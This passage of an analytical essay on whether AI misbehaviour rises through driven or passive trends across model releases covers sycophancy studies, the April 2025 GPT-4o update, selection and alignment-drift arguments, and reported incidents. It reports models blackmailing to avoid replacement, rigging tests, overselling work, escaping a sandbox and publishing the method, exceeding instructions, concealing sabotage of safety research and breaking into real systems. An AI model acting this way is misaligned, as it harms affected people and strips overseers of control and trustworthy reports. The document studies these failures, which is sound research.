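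The audit gives a rate of 3.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 but lists 15 violations, which is 7.3 per cent of 205. The estimated bias for the Sonnet line is an average fall of 1.08 logits per step with either rate, because Sonnet 4.5 is in the middle of the series. The *p*-value is 0.16 with the higher rate and 0.22 with the lower one.

In Mix's terms, the Sonnet line has a minimal trend. The fall from 15 to 2 per cent is almost five times its standard error, so sampling error cannot explain it. Two steps are too few to show that the trend is directed. The Opus models differ by about one violation, well within sampling error.

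The fall in worst severity from 10 to 8 is weak evidence that violations became less serious, because Sonnet 4 had about 30 violations and Sonnet 4.6 had four. The worst of 30 will usually be more severe than the worst of four, even if the typical violation is equally serious. Some failures persisted across generations. Every Claude model tested denied being an AI when an operator's instructions required it, and both 4.6 models took drastic action on their own initiative. Opus 4.6 cut off 2,400 clients from a network after mistaking a routine nightly backup for an attack.

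Part of the improvement may be specific to Anthropic's constitution. GPT-5.2, a recent model that OpenAI trained to follow different rules, broke the constitution in 15.0 per cent of tests, the same rate as the much older Sonnet 4. It broke OpenAI's rules in 2.5 per cent of tests, compared with 5.6 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. A model does much better on its own developer's rules, and the newest Claude models have probably had the most training on Anthropic's. A line of models could therefore improve on this audit by learning the constitution without becoming much better behaved in other ways.

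The researchers ran a similar audit of OpenAI's models against OpenAI's rules, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor. The violation rate fell at every step, from 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 5.1 for GPT-5, 3.9 for GPT-5.1 and 2.5 for GPT-5.2. The average change was −0.54 logits per step (*p* = 0.10). This is the most consistent of these series, but three steps are still too few to tell a driven trend from a passive one.

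### Which models of change the series exclude

The published results exclude only the simplest possibilities.

| Possibility | Excluded? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every release behaves worse than the last | Yes | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on their predecessors |
| Every release behaves better than the last | Yes, on Anthropic's ranking | Mythos 5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview |
| Nothing changes except sampling error | Yes, for the Sonnet line | Violations fell from 15 to 2 per cent |
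| Stasis with real differences between releases | No | Three scores cannot establish a level |
| Unbiased walk | No | Every *p*-value is 0.10 or more |
| Biased walk, in either direction | No | The 95 per cent intervals include zero |
| Sudden shift | No | AICc requires at least six releases |

For the Sonnet line, the 95 per cent interval for the bias runs from −4.5 to +2.4 logits per step, using the higher figure for Sonnet 4.5. A bias at the upper end would take the rate from 2 per cent back to about 18 per cent in the next model. An unbiased walk is as likely to fall as to rise, so a fall in one short line does not point to a driven trend, although a falling average across many lines does.

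Running the same audit on Sonnet 5, a successor to Sonnet 4.6, could count against stasis but could hardly separate an unbiased walk from a biased one. Stasis around the average of the three existing scores predicts a violation rate of about 6 per cent, an unbiased walk predicts 2 per cent, and a biased walk predicts 0.7 per cent. In 205 tests, those rates correspond to about 13, 4 and 1 violations. A sudden shift that arrived with Sonnet 4.6 would also predict about 2 per cent, the same as an unbiased walk.

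Pooling several lines gathers steps faster than waiting for one line to grow. Hunt's method includes a check on whether several series share the same bias and step variance. Eight lines with four steps each would supply the 32 steps needed to detect a bias of half a standard deviation, if the steps are independent. They may not be, because developers copy each other's methods and train on each other's outputs. If steps taken at the same time in different lines have a correlation of 0.3, the 32 steps provide only as much information as about 10 independent ones.

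## What could push a behaviour up or down

If most successors score higher than their predecessors, change is biased upwards, but the count does not show why. Training methods, users' tastes, competition between developers or an accumulation of random changes could each cause the bias. These causes would leave different patterns in the scores, so the tests can help to narrow them down.

A cause can keep scores high without making them rise. Suppose training raises every model's sycophancy score by 30 percentage points, and developers train each new model from scratch in the same way. Every generation would be highly sycophantic, but there would be no bias towards an increase from one generation to the next. Scores would keep rising only if the effect of training grew with each generation or each generation built on the last.

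### Training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests and answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Researchers have mostly blamed preference training for sycophancy, reasoning that people like to be agreed with. Two studies from autumn 2026 cast doubt on this explanation, though they differ on where the push towards sycophancy comes from.

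*Don't Blame The Preferences* covers three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers published a copy from each training stage. The researchers tested whether each copy abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how much it validates people who ask for advice or avoids giving them plain guidance. The table averages the paper's figures over the three models.

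| Test | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates or spares the user | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

By the end of instruction tuning, the advice score had risen by 31 points. Preference training then raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, lowered it in four and left one unchanged, for an average change of +0.3 points. The largest later increase came during OLMo 3's final training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check and uses no preferences. The model became 11.7 points more likely to side with the user's opinion.

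The researchers also looked for the training data responsible. They compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and treated the difference as a "sycophancy direction". They measured how strongly each training example activated it. Instruction examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were instruction datasets. This evidence is weaker than the test scores, because an example can activate the direction without teaching the behaviour. Artificially strengthening the direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but barely changed OLMo 3.

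*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often human raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often in all three collections of ratings, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

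The preference datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the answers it prefers. The margin was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Preference data can therefore push sycophancy up or slightly down, depending on whom developers ask and how.

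AI judges now do much of the rating that people used to do, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another possible push in the instructions that developers give them. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote a marking guide for each value, and none of the guides mentioned sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with these guides, and other copies with guides that favoured the opposite of each value.

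After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for copies trained on the opposite values and 37.9 per cent for a copy with a neutral judge. Each of the 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite, and the average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. But the researchers chose these values because they expected this effect, and when they picked 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant marking guide can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

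The two studies agree that a general human taste for flattery is not the main cause. They disagree about how much preferences can matter, partly because they measured different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured the effect of preference training as three projects ran it, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the ratings but did not train a model on them. Human preferences may also have reached the three open models indirectly, because larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote some of the instruction data.

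A change in training data or marking guides would probably appear as a sudden shift in a series of releases, and in several model families at once if their developers used the same data. Training on the answers of earlier models could make a rise continue over several generations. Suppose each new model inherits half of its teacher model's sycophancy above neutral, and its own training adds 4 points. If the first teacher is neutral, successive generations score 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 points above neutral, and never pass 8. Scores would rise by 4 points every time only if each model inherited all of its teacher's excess.

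### What users want

If users reward flattery, companies have a reason to supply more of it with each release, and in most model families most successors should score higher on it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for this demand in their experiment on decisions. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or extra ones to make participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards, and participants did not know which. Afterwards they rated the conversation from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation. For 1 per cent of participants, one of these choices took effect.

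The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, against averages of about 3.5. One likely reason is that it mentioned fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often when there was one. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though chance could explain this difference (the 95 per cent interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from −3.1 to +0.1 points). These effects are tiny, but they are evidence against a strong preference for more flattery. Participants clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, asking for it again about 5 percentage points more often, so they did notice differences between chatbots.

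The experiment compared only two levels of sycophancy, so users may still prefer the level current models offer. Demand would then pull AI models towards that level, as in the models of change that include a preferred level. Unusually blunt models would tend to have more sycophantic successors and unusually flattering models less sycophantic ones, so the average would settle near the preferred level.

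The decisions were also mostly about money, forecasts and strategy, where users can easily see that facts help. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's figures on people who asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Users' tastes may be different on those two subjects.

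### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback helped push sycophancy up in one well-documented case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, much more flattering. In an exchange that Willison quotes, the updated model called a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a novelty gift "absolutely brilliant".

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed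 to like it, so the company released it.

This does not necessarily contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's result. The trial users judged the whole update, so they may have liked something other than the flattery. A thumbs-up also records a reaction to a single answer, whereas participants in the experiment judged a whole conversation and chose whether to have another. OpenAI said in its first statement on the incident, quoted by Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

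Training can also turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. A common method rewards preferred answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With an agreeable answer and a frank one to choose from, the ideal result of this training is

new odds of the agreeable answer = old odds × *e*^(Δ/β),

where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If users prefer the agreeable answer 55 per cent of the time, the usual reward formula gives Δ = ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that was agreeable half the time becomes agreeable 88 per cent of the time. The calculation leaves out every other reward, including the one that normally restrained GPT-4o.

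OpenAI then pushed sycophancy back down by changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the previous version the next day. A researcher who scored only the versions still in use would miss both the rise and the fall. If developers regularly withdraw their most sycophantic models, they create a soft ceiling that removes part of the upper tail a passive trend would otherwise produce. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and treat bad results as a reason to block a release. This is a more lasting downward push, at least on the behaviour the tests measure.

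Sycophancy can also rise without a change to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, much as a chatbot's memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. If a company introduced such a feature across its products, users would encounter more sycophancy, but researchers who tested the models without profiles would not detect the increase.

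### Competition between developers

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour deceptive and power-seeking AI whatever individual developers intend. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI models meet all three, because they differ from one another, developers reuse old designs and data, and some models win more users.

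Hendrycks then gives reasons why the harmful kinds would spread faster, even if no system intends its own survival. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, so a model gains by telling them what they expect to hear. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes achieve more for its owner. A system deeply embedded in a company's daily work is harder to switch off. An agent with more money and influence does its job better, which encourages others to adopt it.

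Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusions follow. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and breeders have used it to produce obedient and gentle animals. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. They think Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

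Market competition does not have to erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its makers understand it poorly. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because some breeders want aggressive dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

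The comparison has another weakness: if a model misbehaves only when nobody can tell, its developers cannot select against the misbehaviour. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". They reply that a model would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. That answers the claim that selection creates the trait, but it does not show that developers would remove a hidden trait that arose in some other way.

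If Hendrycks is right, deceptive models will gain market share, which is sorting. Rivals will also imitate them, which would bias the steps in many families at once. Under domestication, each behaviour should follow what developers and customers reward, so sycophancy might rise while open rule-breaking falls. The improvements in Anthropic's audits and the rapid withdrawal of the GPT-4o update fit domestication better. But audits record only behaviour that developers can see, and both accounts accept that breeding can change that behaviour.

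*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), examines when that control might fail. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Breeding still carries some risk, because people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, and doing so with AI could produce behaviour that nobody selected for (NESS, 2026). The ecosystem scenario is more dangerous because the systems that best evade removal would leave the most copies.

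Boudry and Friederich agree that "feral" AI, meaning systems that copy themselves with variations outside human control, would be dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry argues that it is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest, so the disagreement is mainly about timing. If such systems did emerge, a record of official releases would be a poor guide to the trend, because it would leave out most of the population.

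### Growing ability and growing spread

As models get better at deceiving or gathering resources, their scores for these behaviours can spread upwards from the floor without any pressure towards the behaviours. This trend is passive, even though the growth in ability is strongly driven.

Ability could also push behaviour directly. Many AI safety researchers expect capable systems to seek resources and try to keep running whatever their goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. If this is right, power-seeking should rise with ability in most families, including those already well above the floor. Sycophancy did not rise with ability in the Gemini series.

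A more general reason to expect spread is the zero-force evolutionary law, which McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed in 2010. According to this law, diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and inheritance, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. They compared this to a new picket fence. The pickets start out identical and nothing drives them to differ, but over the years one loses some paint, another cracks and a third begins to lean.

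The arithmetic is simple for two lines of AI models that start with the same score. If their steps are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared difference between them after *n* steps is

2*n*σ².

If σ is 2 percentage points, the typical difference is 5.7 points after 4 steps and 11.3 after 16. The law predicts this spread but not a rise in the average, which would also require a floor.

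The law is more useful as a baseline. If the lines of many companies stay close together for years, something must be keeping them there, such as shared data, imitation, similar tests or similar customers. So a researcher who finds no trend in the average can still look for forces by checking whether the spread has grown as fast as it would from independent steps.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

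Random change might also tend in one direction. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour using fixed and imperfect measures.

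In this argument, alignment is like a warm pot in a cold room. Warmth concentrated in the pot is a very specific arrangement, and the random motion of molecules destroys it. Alignment may be a similarly specific arrangement of a model's weights. Developers can correct the misalignment they detect, but the kinds they cannot detect build up.

Measured misalignment can fall even as more models become misaligned. If each modification gives an aligned model a 1 per cent chance of becoming misaligned, and developers catch and repair nine cases in ten, then each modification leaves 1 in 1,000 aligned models misaligned and undetected. About 90 per cent of models are still aligned after 100 modifications, but only 37 per cent after 1,000. Over those 1,000 modifications, the cases caught per modification fall from 9 in 1,000 models to about 3, because fewer aligned models are left to become misaligned.

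In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues of 10,000 agents with different chances of becoming misaligned, the process was much slower. Agents that became misaligned quickly were usually caught and replaced, so the more stable ones came to make up more of the population. Alignment fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so about as much was lost between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. It fell much faster when fewer of the original agents were stable.

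In a second toy model, training gradually disabled the detector. Every false alarm trained the simulated AI to suppress alarms, which allowed more real misalignment. Adding a penalty for fooling the detector, such as worse performance at useful work, kept alignment from collapsing. It is unknown whether real AI models face such a penalty.

The hypothesis also has a basic weakness, which Clymer and colleagues point out. A model that hides its misalignment well is in a very specific arrangement too. Random change would favour that state only under two conditions, and nobody has shown that either holds. There would have to be far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and training would have to be able to move a model from one state to the other without making it noticeably worse.

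In their own experiment, Clymer and colleagues tested only whether models become misaligned when nobody selects for alignment. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor punished good behaviour, then gave them dilemmas in which they had to choose between obeying the law and preserving themselves. Llama 3 70B hardly changed. Misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell, as an unbiased random walk might. Clymer and colleagues call the results inconclusive, but think the hypothesis is probably false for current models, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, still reasoned in mostly benign ways.

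If the hypothesis is true, the process is driven, even though each change is random. Suppose a model has 100 separate dispositions, each either aligned or misaligned, and each modification replaces one of them at random. If 90 per cent of the possible replacements are misaligned, a model that is already half misaligned will get worse nine times as often as it gets better. This bias acts even far from the floor, which makes the trend driven in McShea's sense. Clymer and colleagues likewise compare drift to a small, constant incentive towards misalignment.

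If aligned and misaligned replacements are equally common, a half-misaligned model is as likely to improve as to get worse. Models that start fully aligned would still get worse at first, because they cannot become more aligned. Experiments that begin with well-behaved models, as this one did, therefore cannot distinguish a driven trend from a passive one. Researchers would need to start with models that misbehave in about half of tests, fine-tune many copies on different neutral datasets, and count how many get worse.

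## What a driven or a passive reading implies for alignment

A developer whose newer models behave worse can look for the cause and remove it, or hold back the worst models. The more effective option depends on whether the trend is driven or passive, even if average behaviour has worsened by the same amount in both cases.

### Two fields with the same average

Two hypothetical fields of AI models each have 100 independent lineages that start at the floor. In the passive field, the steps have no bias and a standard deviation of 1 point. In the driven field, the steps have a bias of 0.08 points and a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

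After *n* steps, the passive scores form the upper half of a bell curve, with a median of 0.67√*n* and a 95th percentile of 1.96√*n*. The driven scores form nearly a whole bell curve centred on 0.08*n*, with a 95th percentile of 0.08*n* + 0.33√*n*.

| Score | Passive, 100 steps | Driven, 100 steps | Passive, 400 steps | Driven, 400 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 7 | 8 | 13 | 32 |
| Mean | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
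| 95th percentile | 20 | 11 | 39 | 39 |
| Highest of 100, on average | 27 | 13 | 55 | 42 |

The driven and passive fields have the same mean after 100 steps and the same 95th percentile after 400. At 400 steps, the typical driven model scores more than twice as high as the typical passive one, but a chart of the worst twentieth of models would not distinguish the two fields. Real lines of AI models are much shorter, but the long series makes the contrast easy to see.

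### Which remedies work in each field

If the trend is driven, we should expect the next typical model to be worse. In this driven field, only about 66 per cent of successors score worse than their predecessors, so one good release is weak evidence that the trend has ended. The remedy is to find and change the cause, such as a set of instruction data or a reward based on users' ratings.

A passive reading predicts a wider range of outcomes than a driven one. A model at 20 could end up almost anywhere between 0 and 40 after another 100 steps. The average is therefore little help in predicting where any particular model will end up, so developers have to test every release.

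The next table shows the median and 95th percentile after 400 steps if developers adopt a remedy at step 100. Under the release limit, they keep the old version whenever a new one scores above 20, and they replace the few models already above it.

| Remedy | Passive field | Driven field |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 13 and 39 | 32 and 39 |
| Remove the bias | 13 and 39 | 8 and 15 |
| Halve the standard deviation of steps | 9 and 26 | 32 and 36 |
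| Block releases above 20 | 10 and 19 | 20 and 20 |

Removing the bias has no effect in the passive field, which has no bias. More cautious updates make the steps smaller, which helps in the passive field but makes little difference in the driven field.

The release limit caps the worst scores in both fields, but developers have to block about one release in three when lineages are driven and only about one in 50 when they are passive. Blocking a third of releases would give developers a strong commercial reason to raise the limit or to train models to pass the test. Passive lineages end up spread evenly between 0 and 20, while driven lineages cluster just below 20, so a cluster just below a limit is also a sign of a driven trend that the limit is masking.

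Low-scoring models are more useful in the passive field than in the driven one. After 400 steps, a tenth of the passive models still score below 2.5, while the lowest of the 100 driven models scores about 22. A developer could start new lines from the weights of a low-scoring model, and those lines would also start low. Reusing its training recipe might achieve nothing, because a low score in a passive field is largely luck. Training several models with the same recipe would show whether the recipe matters.

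### Why passive does not mean safe

Suppose any model scoring above 45 could do serious damage. After 400 steps, the chance that at least one of the 100 models is above 45 is 92 per cent in the passive field and 6 per cent in the driven one. The passive field is more dangerous until the driven field catches up, which happens quickly. By step 500, about one in eight models in the driven field is above 45.

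The kind of harm therefore matters as much as the kind of trend. Flattery harms users a little at a time across many conversations, so the average level they encounter is a good guide to the damage. A single model that breaks into a computer network can do great damage, so the maximum is a better guide for power-seeking. Under a passive trend, the maximum keeps rising unless something limits it. With 1,000 lineages instead of 100, the highest passive score after 400 steps would average about 69 instead of 55.

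### Randomness within one model

The spread between models is easy to confuse with the inconsistency of a single model, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically, and split each model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Here "bias" means a consistent error in one model's answers, not the bias per step. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 13, its incoherence is 0. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its squared error is the same but its average is right, so its incoherence is 1.

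Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were less incoherent on easy tasks but not on hard ones. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They could measure incoherence only on tasks with a well-defined target, so the result provides little evidence about hidden goals.

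A model can have high incoherence and still make few errors. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2 between one model and the next, incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent while total error falls from 10 to 3.

An average rate of deception does not show how much models differ from one another. If each of ten models deceives at random in 20 per cent of trials, all the variation is within models. If two always deceive and eight never do, the average is still 20 per cent, but all the variation is between models. Withdrawing the two deceptive models would eliminate the deception in the second case, whereas withdrawing any two models in the first would leave the average unchanged.

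A passive trend concerns only the differences between models and how those differences grow, so each model could still behave with perfect consistency. But incoherence makes the trend harder to measure, because an erratic model needs more trials before its score is reliable.

### When scores fall

A mean that keeps falling towards the floor suggests a driven trend, but the driver may be the developers' own effort, and the trend may last only as long as that effort does. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes such an effort at Anthropic, where he leads the alignment science team. Early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, had worried him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged the tests of its own code, and most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced.

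Anthropic then added some example data, training prompts and data for its reward model. According to Leike, misbehaviour like blackmail fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. He calls such simple interventions very effective, but adds that it would also be easy to make an equally capable malicious Claude.

How quickly the gains would disappear after corrective training stops depends on what a new model inherits. Suppose a model would score 30 without corrective training and 5 with it. If the developer then stops correcting, a next model trained from scratch scores 30. One that starts from its predecessor's weights starts at 5 and rises only as fast as the remaining pressure pushes it up. Until the correction stopped, the record of released models would be the same in both cases.

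Unreleased versions could show what the effort is suppressing. Leike reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release. More encouragingly, Anthropic found that even versions of Claude Mythos Preview from before its most effective corrective training were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. These versions had probably already had some corrective training, though, so they do not show what would happen without any.

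A developer could score each generation just before and just after corrective training. If the pre-correction scores rose from one generation to the next while the post-correction scores fell, the corrective training would be masking an upward push. If both fell, the improvement would be less likely to reverse.

Other researchers also think the outcome depends on continued work. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

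### Rarer failures that do more harm

All the tests for driven and passive trends use rates or scores of bad behaviour. Harm also depends on how often people use a model and on how much damage each failure does:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × harm per failure.

If a new model fails a fifth as often as the old one, but people give it three times as many tasks and each failure does four times the damage, expected harm rises to 2.4 times its old level.

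In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin" and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the expert for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts wrongly. Its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people give it more freedom and watch it less.

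The incidents Anthropic reported involved earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. The model tried to hide a rule violation in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

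Anthropic's automated audits had not revealed how serious these failures could be, because they did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. A trend calculated from the audit scores would not have revealed it either.

On at least one measure, the propensity itself got worse. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview a record in which it had already begun to undermine safety research. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on the model, it continued the sabotage in 7 to 12 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for Opus 4.6. Its reasoning concealed the sabotage in 65 per cent of those cases, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

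Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the chance of an attempt halves but the chance that it succeeds triples, the chance of harm rises by 50 per cent. The company judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Later incidents show how much a failure rate depends on opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, a rate of about 1 in 120 million. Three of the four came from a set of roughly 141,000 transcripts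 in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 47,000.

The rate of unauthorised actions was far higher in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The same model had done better than almost every earlier Claude in Anthropic's general audit.

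By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, so researchers should not plot it as a measured change in the models' behaviour.

### Barak and Greenblatt on the state of alignment

In spring 2026, two researchers gave very different accounts of current models. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures. He sees no very significant scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and no significant collusion between models. Developers can therefore use models to monitor one another, which he considers perhaps the best news in AI safety so far.

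In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some kinds of difficult task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt thinks the models are trying to appear successful, mainly because training rewards work that looks good when graders cannot easily check it.

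Barak and Greenblatt disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Barak counts dishonesty and cheating among the unsolved problems, and thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Greenblatt does not believe the models have coherent goals of their own or sabotage their work on purpose. He also thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that the problems he describes will be much reduced within a year, though he expects similar ones to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

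Much of the difference between them comes from the tasks they have in mind. Greenblatt often runs models for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of their ability. Ordinary audits include little work of this kind, so scores could improve on the audits and worsen on his tasks. He found that Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5 but cheated more. However, he had switched to tasks that invite cheating at around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so his comparison cannot show whether the newer model is more prone to cheating.

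The ancestor–descendant test could settle part of this. Researchers would give successive models from many lines the same hard tasks, and experts would grade each piece of work twice, first after a quick look and then after a thorough check. The first grade minus the second measures how much better the work looks than it is. Greenblatt suspects that models are improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful. If so, this difference should usually grow from one model to its successor. The difference can be negative, when work is better than it looks, so a floor at zero could not explain a rising average.

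The reversed minimum test could address another of Greenblatt's guesses, that Mythos Preview behaves somewhat better than earlier models on the whole but worse in its most extreme actions. Researchers would need to run the same number of trials on each model and check whether the most serious failures become milder as average behaviour improves.

No test on past releases can show whether scheming will appear in more capable models. Barak himself warns that if it did, alignment would become hard even to measure, because models already understand their situation well. Leike notes that much current alignment work depends on researchers still being able to read and understand what models produce. Past scores would be a poor guide to models whose work people could no longer follow.

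The tests also cannot show how much improvement is enough. If the failure rate halves with each generation while the harm per failure triples, expected harm rises by 50% each generation, even if the number of tasks stays the same.
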